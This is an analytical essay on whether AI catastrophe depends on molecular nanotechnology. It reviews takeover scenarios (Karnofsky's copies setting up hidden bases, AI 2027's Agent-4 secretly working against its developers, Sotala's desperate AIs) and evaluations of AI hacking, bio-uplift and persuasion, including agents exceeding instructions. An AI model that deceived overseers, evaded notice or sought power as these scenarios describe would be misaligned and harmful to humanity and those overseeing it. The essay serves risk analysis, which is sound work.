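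$$T = 1 - (1 - N)(1 - R) = 1 - 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.44$$

If chemists proved molecular nanotechnology impossible, the chance that a hostile superintelligence would cause a catastrophe would fall from 44 percent to 20 percent. The critics' point is important because it would remove more than half of the danger, but it would not remove all of it. If the chance of a hostile superintelligence arriving is 10 percent, the overall risk would fall from 4.4 percent to 2 percent.

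Removing nanotechnology lowers the total by $N(1 - R)$, so the effect depends heavily on $R$. If $R$ is 0.01, the total drops from about 0.31 to 0.01, and the critics are right, for practical purposes, that the danger rested on nanotechnology. If $R$ is 0.8, the total drops from 0.86 to 0.8, and hardly anyone would change their plans. People who argue about assemblers may therefore be disagreeing mostly about $R$, which no fact about assemblers can settle. $R$ may also be high for a catastrophe that kills a million people and close to zero for extinction.

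The figure of 0.44 applies only if the AI can try every plan. If a failed attempt would alert people and get the AI shut down, it has only one try and will choose its best plan. The total is then 0.3 with nanotechnology and 0.2 without it, so removing nanotechnology lowers the total by much less.

The calculation also changes if the routes share a cause of failure. Suppose that every route requires the AI to escape notice while it prepares, and that it has a 40 percent chance of doing so. If it does escape notice, nanotechnology works with probability 0.75 and the other routes with probability 0.5, independently of each other. If people notice, everything fails. Nanotechnology still succeeds 30 percent of the time overall, and the other routes 20 percent, but the total is now

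$$0.4 \times (1 - 0.25 \times 0.5) = 0.35$$

In this version, the other routes' chance of success depends heavily on why nanotechnology fails. If the reason is purely chemical, the AI's chance of escaping notice is unchanged and the other routes keep their 20 percent. If the reason is that people would always catch an AI making preparations, the other routes fail too and the total is zero. If we learned only that the nanotechnology plan would fail, and not why, we should suspect that the AI had been caught. The chance that the other routes succeed would then fall to $0.05 / 0.7$, or about 7 percent.

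Objections about what intelligence can achieve give critics a better argument than the claim that diamondoid bacteria are absurd, because they also apply to scenarios without nanotechnology. If thinking cannot replace slow laboratory work, or if an AI that depends on human suppliers will sooner or later make one of them suspicious, that also counts against a plan to design a new pathogen or secretly build an army of robots. These objections count for less against persuasion and hacking, which an AI could practise without a laboratory. Objections that concern only the chemistry of assemblers, such as the difficulty of placing carbon atoms on a diamond surface, do not apply to cyberattacks or persuasion.

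Defenders can make the opposite mistake of making $R$ large too easily. In the *For FAI* thread, one commenter suggested that an AI might write patterns to a spinning hard disk that would somehow assemble machines smaller than atoms. leplen replied that this was physically impossible. The commenter conceded that the chance was practically zero, but said there must be thousands of equally wild ideas and the AI needed only one to work. leplen compared this to a financial adviser who recommends lottery tickets because if you buy enough, one has to win.

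The chance that at least one of many unlikely routes works depends on how unlikely each one is. If $n$ independent routes each succeed with probability $p$, that chance is $1 - (1 - p)^n$, which is 63 percent for a thousand routes at one in a thousand each but only 0.1 percent at one in a million. Nobody can tell which of these is closer for routes that nobody has thought of yet, and any route that breaks a law of physics adds nothing. A convincing case for a large $R$ therefore has to come from routes that people can describe and examine.

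### Official lists of AI dangers

Molecular nanotechnology is not a main category in the lists of severe dangers that governments and AI companies publish. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI singles out four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's 2025 frameworks also concentrate on weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research, and Google DeepMind's adds cyberattacks and manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a large group of experts wrote for governments, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

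So a person can share the main official worries about AI without having any opinion on assemblers. The lists are much weaker evidence about whether assemblers are possible, because companies design their frameworks largely around abilities they can test in current models, and no current model could be tested for building a nanofactory. "Loss of control" also describes an outcome, whatever the method, so it would include an AI that built a nanofactory. And many of the listed dangers are forms of misuse that could kill very large numbers of people without coming near extinction. The lists therefore count against the broad claim that fear of AI catastrophe rests on nanotechnology, but they do not show that an AI could kill everyone without it.

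### Drexler's view of AI

Drexler is not among the firmest supporters of the case for AI takeover, as we would expect him to be if it simply followed from the case for nanotechnology. In his talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) argued that people had formed the wrong picture of advanced AI by starting from humans, the only intelligent things they knew, and imagining a single mind with goals of its own. He preferred to start from how developers make AI systems, through research and development, and from the tasks those systems perform.

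Drexler expected developers to automate more and more tasks until AI services could do practically anything, including creating new services. AI would then speed up its own development, but the improvement would be in a whole body of technology, and no single system would need to try to make itself smarter. His example of a superintelligence without ambitions is a translation program with more knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology than any human translator, which only translates text from one language into another. He agreed that people would also want agents, meaning systems that plan and act towards goals, but expected them to have limited tasks, time and resources. For important decisions, he expected the people in charge to want a choice of plans, because they would not want to give up their power.

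Drexler argued that an AI trying to seize the world would have to overthrow the government of China, among others, and succeed the first time against surveillance and AI systems whose abilities it did not know. An intelligent system, he said, would see that this was a bad plan. He called such attempts "a very small part of scenario space" and successful ones a smaller part still. He thought takeover was worth worrying about, but "not the dominant concern".

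He was more afraid of instability. AI-written propaganda might push elections in wild directions, an arms race might end in nuclear war, or somebody might release a hacking system that wrecks the computers everyone depends on. None of these dangers involves molecular nanotechnology. He had not given up on the technology and still expected what he called "physics-limited production technology", though he joked that nanotechnology had replaced advanced AI as the unmentionable subject. He hoped the enormous increase in production would make cooperation more attractive, because nearly everyone could become much better off.

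Belief in nanotechnology and belief in AI takeover are thus logically independent, and some people hold one without the other. Yudkowsky holds both, but Drexler defends the technology while doubting the takeover. leplen doubted the technology but still expected that an AI could take over without it.

Drexler's reasons for doubt are open to challenge. He conceded that a learning system released onto the internet to make as much money as possible could lead to "nasty scenarios", and developers may not keep every agent within the limits he expected. His point about China is also strongest if rival governments' technology is about as good as the AI's. An AI that secretly built the first self-copying factory would have much less reason to fear them, so nanotechnology would matter a great deal to this part of Drexler's own argument.

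## Routes to AI catastrophe that use existing kinds of technology

Many people who worry about AI think it could cause a catastrophe without molecular nanotechnology. They expect a hostile AI, or people misusing AI, to rely on hacking, pathogens, drones, robots and persuasion, all of which already exist in some form. Their accounts differ mainly in how capable the AI has to be and how much help people give it.

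### Outnumbering humanity

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky (2022) argued that AI systems no cleverer than people could defeat humanity by sheer numbers. He considered a scenario in which developers keep building systems with human-like abilities in research and planning, and these systems cooperate to overthrow humanity. He left aside why they would attack. He thinks they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everybody.

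The argument starts from the fact that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it afterwards. Whoever trains the first human-level AI could therefore run a great many copies of it. To estimate how many, Karnofsky used figures from the "biological anchors" report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates the computing power needed to train and run such a system. He assumed that training takes $10^{30}$ arithmetical operations and that one copy, working at about human speed, uses $10^{14}$ operations per second. Spending the same amount of computation again on running copies would then provide

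$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds}$$

of work. That is about 300 million years, or 300 million copies running for a year each. Karnofsky compared this with the staff of Intel or Google (more than 1,000 times as many), the US armed forces with their reserves (more than 100 times as many) and the world's working-age population (5 to 10 percent). A copy that never sleeps also works 8,760 hours a year, over four times as long as a full-time employee.

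The number of copies depends on the ratio of the compute needed to train the AI to the compute needed to run it, and both figures are very uncertain. Karnofsky was imagining an AI that arrives fairly soon, around 2036, and assumed that running it would take a tenth of the compute in the report's central estimate. Combining that central estimate with his own figure for training would give only about 30 million copies. But he points out that using the report's central assumptions throughout would give more copies than he estimated, because they also assume that training takes much more compute.

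The first copies could also increase their numbers by earning money to rent more computers and by finding ways to run more copies on the same machines. Karnofsky thinks this could quickly produce billions of copies, many with the skills of highly paid scientists, programmers and financial traders.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a later scenario, gives a smaller figure. Its fictional company, OpenBrain, runs 300,000 copies of its best system at about 50 times human speed. This is equivalent to 15 million people, a twentieth of Karnofsky's estimate, though each copy is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain had about 3,000 employees early in the story, so its workforce has grown several thousandfold. Yet its progress on AI methods is only about 50 times faster than it would be without AI, because the researchers have to wait for computers to run their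 experiments. Designing and building weapons also takes materials, machine tools and physical tests, so hundreds of millions of extra minds might speed it up far less than proportionally.

Karnofsky agrees that switching off the computers would make things harder for the AIs, but he expects them to look first for what he calls an "AI headquarters", a place where they can run servers and factories without interference. They might use payment, deception or threats to get people to rent property for them. They might exploit security holes in a company's servers and appear to be doing their jobs while working on something else. If armies already let AI operate many of their drones, the AIs might be able to defend some territory or make a deal with a government. A headquarters with enough weapons and human allies could deter an attack, as many small countries do.

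Until they were ready, the AIs would mostly behave well and let people build more of them. Karnofsky compares them to a population before a revolution, which doesn't rise up until it sees a real chance of winning. He expects some warning signs, such as individual systems getting caught stealing or lying, but doubts that these would make the whole world stop using AI.

This scenario depends almost entirely on the AIs cooperating with one another. Karnofsky argues that a balance of power among AIs does not protect people if all the AIs are against them. He is responding to the view, held by many people, that the systems of rival companies and governments will keep each other in check. His conclusion follows if all the AIs are against people, but the essay does not defend that premise. He also says little about how the AIs would coordinate, beyond suggesting that they could open email accounts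 and write to each other. If only a tenth of the copies rebelled and the rest helped people find them, humanity would have the numerical advantage.

Restricting the number of AIs might not remove the danger either. Karnofsky quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who describes such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". As long as anyone can rent computing power, a single escaped system could make a few copies of itself, recruit some people, earn money and multiply. To outsiders, this might look like a group of investors renting servers.

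### Familiar weapons and partial abilities

In 2023, several prominent sceptics said they could see no plausible way for a computer program to end humanity. One reply was that people should not expect an exotic weapon, because the stronger side in a lopsided conflict usually wins by ordinary means. The Spaniards conquered the Aztec empire with steel, gunpowder, sieges and the diseases they carried. People are driving chimpanzees towards extinction mostly by clearing forests and hunting, even though killing them is illegal. An AI that was a good enough strategist might likewise defeat humanity with drones, robots, pathogens and cyberweapons that people could recognise and understand.

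This reply cited Stuxnet as an example of what software can do. The computer worm damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant while the operators' screens showed normal readings. In the scenario that accompanied the reply, an AI begins as a trusted adviser to an AI company. It secretly takes over rival companies' systems, then encourages governments and businesses to put robots in their armies and factories. By then it has many ways to kill people. The harder task is automating the economy first, so that the AI is self-sufficient.

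The comparisons are weaker than they look. The Spaniards arrived with ships, weapons and bodies, and tens of thousands of local allies fought alongside them. Stuxnet shows that software can secretly do physical damage, but experts spent a long time building it for one kind of target, and it killed nobody. Some readers of the scenario also objected that it works only if people let AI control the robot factories, killer drones and laboratories. If people kept control of these, or had a friendly AI guard them, an extremely intelligent hostile AI might still have no way to carry out its plan.

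Kaj Sotala (2018) argues in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* that an AI could be dangerous without being superintelligent. He uses the term "crucial capabilities" for abilities that would let an AI do enormous damage, and concentrates on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. An AI that was brilliant at one of these and mediocre at everything else might still be able to cause a catastrophe. The book chapter that the post summarises, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, adds that such abilities could emerge at any point between today's narrower systems and superintelligence.

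How capable the AI would have to be depends on its opponents. The same skill in biological warfare might be disastrous for a badly prepared world but achieve little against a well-defended one. Sotala also points out that human-level intelligence is enough for some disasters, since anyone with authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war.

Sotala distinguished the ability to cause a catastrophe from the ability to take over the world. Bostrom had called a lead large enough to give an AI complete control of the world a "decisive strategic advantage". Sotala defined a "major strategic advantage" as enough to cause serious harm worldwide and kill at least ten million people. An AI with only a major strategic advantage would probably lose in the end, but it might attack anyway because it saw a rival as a threat.

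Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI has a 20 percent chance of taking over if it acts now and a 50 percent chance if it prepares for two years. If there is a 40 percent chance each year that another AI moves first and ruins the plan, waiting succeeds with probability

$$0.5 \times 0.6^2 = 0.18$$

so the AI does better by acting immediately, although it will probably fail. Sotala calls one of his scenarios "the wars of the desperate AIs". In it, several systems attack for this reason and do catastrophic damage before people contain them. An AI in this position has no time to invent molecular nanotechnology. It has to use whatever weapons are available.

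### Power that people hand over

Yudkowsky's AI has to escape from its developers or deceive them while it secretly builds its own industry. Sotala listed several reasons why people might instead give an AI its freedom. A company might do so to keep up with competitors, a criminal to cause harm, and others because they believe the AI deserves freedom or is safe. People close to death might release one in desperation. An AI officially confined to advising a company could still be in charge, because no manager would want to risk their job by ignoring advice that had never been wrong.

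*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, develops this possibility in most detail. It has two endings, one in which OpenBrain slows down and one in which it keeps racing against a Chinese competitor. The title refers to the year in which its authors then thought AI with general human-level abilities was most likely to arrive. In November 2025, they added a note explaining that their median estimates had been somewhat later.

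In the racing ending, researchers find evidence that OpenBrain's best system, Agent-4, is secretly working against them. The evidence is circumstantial and the Chinese competitor is only two months behind, so a committee of company and government representatives votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4 and gain power on its behalf. Agent-5 becomes an adviser to politicians and generals and persuades the US military that China is developing terrifying weapons, while China's AI makes the same argument about the US in Beijing.

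Both governments create special economic zones in which AI plans the factories and people follow its instructions. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month. The American and Chinese AIs then agree on a shared successor, which people welcome as part of a peace treaty. The successor keeps expanding until mid-2030, when it kills most of humanity with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

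For most of the AI 2027 scenario, the AI needs neither a hidden factory nor a person to mix chemicals for it, because it gains industrial capacity by being useful. Agent-5, the scenario's superintelligence, relies on office politics and lobbying, and gives decision-makers reasons to believe it is safe, which they already want to believe. Kokotajlo and colleagues do not claim that a superintelligence could talk anybody into anything, and they think the plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics and lobbying as a typical corporate lobbyist.

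The robots require bolder assumptions. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that a car factory today produces about its own weight in cars in less than a year, and suppose that a fully robotic economy could double in about a year, or faster while it can trade with people. If output started at a million robots a month and doubled every year, the factories would make about 32 million more in the following eighteen months, compared with about five billion people of working age. So either growth has to accelerate, as the scenario assumes, or the AI has to manage with far fewer workers than humanity uses.

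Kokotajlo and colleagues speculate that the robot economy might eventually resemble a new kind of algae that doubles twice a day and spreads across the oceans. That would be hard to distinguish from the self-copying machines in Yudkowsky's scenarios. But in Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, humanity loses its last plausible chance of control at the end of 2027, before the large build-up of robots begins. The takeover therefore does not depend on the most exotic technology, although what happens afterwards might.

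Describing the final attack as existing technology is also an exaggeration. Drones and biological weapons exist, but nobody has a biological weapon as capable as the one in the story, and people disagree about whether such weapons could kill everyone. The argument now depends on much better versions of existing technology rather than on a kind of machine that nobody has built.

### How well AI can hack

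Hacking is the easiest of these abilities to test, because a model can attack a simulated network without hurting anyone. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, built one such network, called The Last Ones. The model has to steal protected data from a fictional company by completing a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the evaluators group the steps into nine milestones and let each attempt use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes.

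AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish the whole attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also solved 73 percent of AISI's expert-level exercises in finding and exploiting individual weaknesses. Before April 2025, no model could solve any of these exercises.

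AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview did better still, finishing The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves an attack on an industrial control system. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few for precise estimates. Three successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 11 to 60 percent, and six with about 31 to 83 percent.

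Small gains in per-step reliability make a large difference to a model's chance of completing a long attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, a model would have to get 96.3 percent of steps right to finish three times in ten, and 98.4 percent to finish six times in ten. At 98.4 percent, an operation of 500 steps would succeed only about once in 3,000 attempts. Real agents can retry failed steps, so they should do better. But a campaign against humanity would have far more than 32 steps, and its victims could undo some of them.

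AISI also measures progress by how long a human expert would need to do the hacking tasks that models complete with 80 percent reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this time was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since exceeded both trends. The tests are now too easy to measure how far ahead these models are. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and the longest would take an expert only 12 hours.

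More computing power also helps AI agents hack. Folkerts and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each time they multiplied the computing power available for an attempt, performance rose by a similar amount, and they saw no sign of a plateau. This matters for Karnofsky's argument because an AI that stole or rented more servers could use them to become a better hacker.

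All these attacks took place under easy conditions. The model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, much of the usual security software was missing, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company systems, but says it cannot tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a RAND comparison of AI agents with human hackers, likewise says that tests now probably need human defenders who can detect and respond to attacks.

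The security company Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved all of Irregular's individual exercises in attacking networks, while Sol solved 94 percent. The score for finding and exploiting software weaknesses rose from 85 to 100 percent, but the score for evasion rose only from 51 to 52 percent. Irregular thinks Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it did not see the model break into fully hardened targets. The evasion score is especially relevant to takeover, since most of the plans fail if people notice the preparations.

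According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, some sceptics note that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and that its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This is good evidence that releasing such a model does not cause immediate disaster, but weaker evidence about a future AI with hostile aims of its own. However, agents have already exceeded their instructions in milder ways. AISI found that they took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one exercise.

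Hacking matters in these scenarios chiefly because it could give an AI money, computers and somewhere to hide, since stealing a company's data does not itself kill anyone. The evidence supports that part of Karnofsky's argument fairly well, at least where security is poor. It gives much less support to the idea that AIs could seize the world's armies by hacking military computers, which are among the systems people have most reason to defend.

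### How much AI helps with biology

Evidence on biological risks is harder to collect, partly because nobody can ethically test the feared outcome. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published the most direct experiment on beginners, a randomised trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other could not. In the group with AI, 5.2 percent completed the full set of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the other group.

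Those percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With such small numbers, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is wide, running roughly from 9 percentage points against AI to 6 points in its favour. The upper end would mean that AI nearly doubled the success rate. The trial is therefore strong evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence that the models gave no help.

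The result is relevant to loss of control as well as misuse. An AI trying to make a biological weapon would need somebody to do the physical work, unless it had a suitable automated laboratory. If it relied on an untrained person it had hired or deceived, it would face much the same difficulty as the AI models in the trial, which had to help beginners do unfamiliar manual work. A more capable AI might give much better instructions, and it could also look for somebody with experience.

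Developers' more recent assessments suggest that the danger is greater from people who already have skills and money. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups seeking to cause harm. It also judged that the model had not crossed the company's more serious threshold, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and its findings do not contradict the trial, which tested older models with people who had little experience.

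Uplift is also relative, so a large uplift can leave the chance of success small. If AI raised a group's chance of causing a mass-casualty catastrophe from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, that chance would triple, but the group would still almost certainly fail. The total risk would then depend on how many groups tried. No published trial measures a group's chance of causing a pandemic. That chance depends on many things besides laboratory skill, including how quickly health authorities respond.

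Safeguards can reduce this risk when people ask an AI for help. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says the company trained the model so that it can refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. Such refusals would do little against an AI that itself wanted the weapon. People would then have to rely on training to give the AI better aims, or on controls over laboratories and materials.

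### How persuasive AI is

Persuasion matters to nearly all of these scenarios, because an AI without robots has to get people to act for it. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Donations are better evidence than surveyed opinions, because people can easily say they have changed their minds when nothing is at stake.

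Nobody has shown that an AI's advantage over a canvasser in getting people to donate would extend to getting them to help it evade its owners. Donating is legal and respectable, and donors lose only what they choose to give, whereas a technician who copied a company's most valuable model for a stranger would risk prison.

Secret recruitment also has a cost that fundraising does not, because a person who says no may tell somebody. Suppose that an AI approaches one stranger after another, and that each has a 0.1 percent chance of agreeing to help and a 1 percent chance of reporting it. These figures are invented. The chance that it finds a helper before anyone reports it is

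$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.01} \approx 0.09$$

or 9 percent. If the AI became three times as persuasive, this would rise to only 23 percent. An AI that could make people less likely to report it would gain at least as much.

An AI could avoid much of the problem by hiding what it is, because people who think they are working for an ordinary employer have nothing suspicious to report. The problem hardly arises in *AI 2027*, where Agent-5 speaks openly to officials who asked for its advice. The experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues is more relevant to this sort of influence than to recruiting traitors, but it does not show whether an AI could keep a government's confidence for years while rival politicians, foreign intelligence services and other AIs tried to expose it.

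### Whether this replaces one speculation with several

A critic who rejects molecular nanotechnology might see these routes as further speculation, each with its own implausible steps. Sotala and others reply that the steps matter less when several routes lead to the same result. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls this a disjunctive model of risk, whereas in a conjunctive model a disaster requires several conditions to hold together.

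*Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) describes several ways AIs might gain a decisive advantage. Someone might discover how to run powerful AI on computers that already exist in large numbers. AIs might design faster and faster hardware, or more and more intelligent successors. Or people might gradually hand over their work and decisions because AI is cheaper. Sotala concluded that people have to deal with all of these paths, not just one. He also noted that the paths can combine. For example, an AI that had gradually acquired a lot of power might then find a way to improve itself very quickly.

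Each route requires several steps. In Karnofsky's scenario, people must build enough AIs or leave enough computing power for sale, and the AIs must want to overthrow humanity, cooperate, find a safe base, and turn their numbers into military strength. If each of these five steps had a 50 percent chance given the earlier ones, the chance of all five happening would be about 3 percent. The routes also share some steps. Every takeover scenario requires an AI with hostile or indifferent aims, for example, so a reliable way to give AIs good aims would prevent all of these scenarios, with or without nanotechnology.

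People can test arguments that rely on existing technologies, which is an advantage over arguments about assemblers. AISI can count how many steps of an attack a model completes and repeat the test on next year's model. If evasion scores stay near 50 percent, or if trials with newer models again find no benefit to novices, people who believe in these routes should lower their estimates of the risk. Nobody can run comparable tests on a molecular assembler, because no working example exists.

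The critic is right that these tests do not show that an AI could take over. Each measures one ability in isolation, on a small scale and with little or no opposition. Nobody has measured whether an AI could combine these abilities over several years against people trying to stop it. Scenario writers assume that the AI is clever enough to do so, much as Yudkowsky assumes that his AI can work out how to build a nanofactory. The gap in the evidence is smaller for a mass-casualty catastrophe through misuse, because the people using the AI can already act physically, have money and intend harm, and they do not have to control the world afterwards.

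The routes also differ in what would stop them. A company might prevent Karnofsky's AIs from setting up a headquarters by watching its servers closely, but monitoring would not stop an adviser like Agent-5 if the people reading the warnings voted to ignore them. A government could block Agent-5's route by refusing to let AI run its factories and armies, but this would not protect anyone from a small group using a stolen model to develop a pathogen.

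## Whether molecular nanotechnology is physically possible, and what has been built

People disagree about whether anyone could build molecular nanotechnology, whereas hacking tools and pathogens already exist and the only argument is about how much harm an AI could do with them. In 2001 a Nobel Prize-winning chemist said that nobody would ever build it. His best-known objections turned out to be weak, but other critics have raised stronger ones, and a Canadian company recently reported experiments relevant to some of those.

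### The Drexler–Smalley dispute

Richard Smalley of Rice University shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped molecules of carbon. He was a leading advocate of American nanotechnology research, and he said that reading Drexler's *Engines of Creation* had started his interest in the field. In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (Scientific American, 2001), he asked how soon people would see the tiny robots Drexler imagined and wrote, "The simple answer is never."

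Smalley's reasons came from how chemical bonds behave. The electrons that hold one atom in place respond to the position of every other atom nearby. A machine that inserts an atom must therefore control the neighbouring atoms too, and Smalley counted 5 to 15 of them in an ordinary reaction. He assumed that each would need its own manipulator. Manipulators are also made of atoms, so they would not all fit in the reaction region, which is only about a nanometre across. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. His "sticky fingers" problem was that an atom would often stick to the manipulator carrying it and not come off in the right place.

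Drexler's designs use a single tool to carry one molecule to the workpiece, rather than a finger for each atom. The other atoms stay in place because they are already bonded to their neighbours. Freitas and Merkle add that if crowding caused problems, engineers could make parts of 10 to 100 atoms by ordinary chemistry and position those instead. The ribosome does something similar when it joins ready-made amino acids.

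The sticky fingers problem is more serious, but it doesn't prove that molecular nanotechnology is impossible. When a tool pulls away from the workpiece, the weakest bond will usually break, so the load stays behind if it is bonded more strongly to the workpiece than to the tool. Only some combinations of tool, load and workpiece will meet this condition, so a designer has to choose carefully.

In 2003 Drexler published an open letter accusing Smalley of attacking a straw man. He wrote that assemblers, like enzymes and ribosomes, don't need such fingers. Baum printed the letter with three more that followed. Smalley agreed that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but asked where the machine would get its enzymes and how it would detect damaged ones. He added that enzymes work in water, and that life in water produces wood and bone but no steel or silicon crystals. He argued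 that an assembler working in water could therefore make little that modern industry needs, and that one working without water would require a kind of chemistry that "has eluded us for centuries".

Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the molecules together, and chemical groups fixed beside the reaction site would do some of what water does for an enzyme. Chemists already make diamond, metals and semiconductors without enzymes. In a 2004 letter, included in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, he wrote that he had heard of scientists who shared Smalley's conclusion, but of none who would endorse the claim that controlled synthesis needs water. Drexler was not a neutral judge of his opponents' opinions, but chemists routinely carry out selective reactions in dry solvents, so Smalley's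 claim about water was a poor argument.

In his final letter, Smalley raised the subtler objection that pushing two molecules together would produce some reaction, but usually the wrong one. Ten reacting atoms can move in 30 independent directions, three for each atom, and the reaction has to follow a particular path through all of them. A robot arm controls only a few directions.

Richard Jones, a British physicist who is sceptical of Drexler's designs, thinks this argument would rule out ordinary chemistry as well. In *If biology is so smart*, a series of posts on his blog Soft Machines, he points out that nothing guides the molecules in a flask, yet chemists often get the product they want. He compares the energy of the atoms to a landscape. The starting materials lie in one valley and the products in another, and the molecules nearly always cross by the lowest pass because every other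 route takes much more energy. Attaching one molecule to a surface removes some of the ways it can move, which should make the landscape simpler.

Jones also cited an experiment in which Hla and colleagues used a microscope tip to drag two iodobenzene molecules together and join them into one larger molecule, biphenyl. He noted that they worked at 20 K (−253 °C) and had to inject electrons to make the reaction happen, because pushing the molecules together was not enough.

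One of Smalley's objections still stands. He had never seen a convincing argument that the reactions suitable for mechanosynthesis would form anything but "a very, very short list". A machine that copies itself needs enough reactions to build all its own parts, including its tools. Chemists have no general principle that tells them how long the list is, so they can only find out whether it is long enough by trying reactions one at a time.

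### Heat, friction and surfaces

Jones does not think Drexler's machines would break any physical law, but he expects them to be far harder to build than their supporters suppose. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, he gives two main reasons, which are the strong forces between surfaces at the nanoscale and Brownian motion, the constant jostling that heat causes. He expects both problems to be worst for machines that have to work in ordinary surroundings rather than in a very cold vacuum.

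The rate of errors caused by heat depends sharply on stiffness. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre strays by about 0.02 nanometres. Suppose it makes an error whenever it strays six times as far, or 0.12 nanometres, a little less than the length of a bond between two carbon atoms. If the wobble follows a bell curve, this happens about once in 500 million operations. An arm half as stiff wobbles $\sqrt{2}$ times as much, and its error rate rises to about one in 45,000. A machine that turned out only slightly less stiff than designed could therefore be useless.

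Drexler did this kind of calculation in *Nanosystems*. Jones accepts the method, but objects in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology* that Drexler applied it only to the tip of a positioning arm. Keeping the tip's wobble smaller than an atom is necessary but may not be sufficient. Jones wanted simulations of fairly complicated machines in which heat also shakes the mounting that holds the mechanism.

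A reply in the LessWrong thread *The hard limits of hard nanotech* points out that scanning microscopes already position their tips with atomic precision at room temperature. This is good evidence that heat does not prevent precise positioning in general. But the frame of such a microscope is enormous compared with a molecule and hardly moves, and an arm a hundred nanometres long, on a mounting of similar size, would not have such a stable base.

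Surface forces are a separate difficulty. A cube of side $L$ has a surface area of $6/L$ per unit of volume, so a part 10 nanometres across has 100,000 times as much surface for its volume as a part a millimetre across. Small parts therefore tend to stick together or lose a lot of energy to friction. Freitas and Merkle reply that designers have known about this since 1959, when Feynman suggested running tiny bearings without oil, and that later designers have calculated and simulated bearings in detail. Their reply addresses individual parts, but not how a machine with hundreds of parts would behave.

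Jones has also argued that the surface of a very small diamond sphere would rearrange into graphite. The LessWrong reply gives adamantane as a counterexample, a molecule made of a ten-carbon piece of the diamond lattice with hydrogen atoms covering its surface. It melts at 270 °C and crystallises again without becoming graphite. So hydrogen can protect a tiny piece of diamond, though a machine would still have to expose bare carbon wherever it was adding atoms.

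In *The future of nanotechnology*, Jones calls the molecular machinery of living cells Drexler's "most compelling argument", but he argues that evolution, though often clumsy, should have found its best solutions at the smallest scale. Molecular machines were the first problem life had to solve, so evolution has worked on them longest and began with the fewest earlier designs to work around. If he is right, engineers may find that soft machines that work in water are hard to improve on. At a 2005 debate in Nottingham, which the physicist Philip Moriarty helped write up, one speaker accepted viruses and enzymes as "a tremendous existence proof" for a radical form of nanotechnology, then asked whether they also proved that Drexler's form was feasible.

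Supporters acknowledge that technical problems remain unsolved. The Nanofactory Collaboration has kept a list of them since 2001. The list includes the problems that Moriarty and Jones raised, and the Collaboration describes it as "almost certainly incomplete".

### The 2006 review and a failed forecast

*A Matter of Size* (2006), the US National Research Council's review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions a molecular manufacturing system could use, how many errors it would make, how fast it would run or how efficiently it would use energy. The report did not find that molecular manufacturing was impossible, and it recommended funding researchers who could test the theory with experiments.

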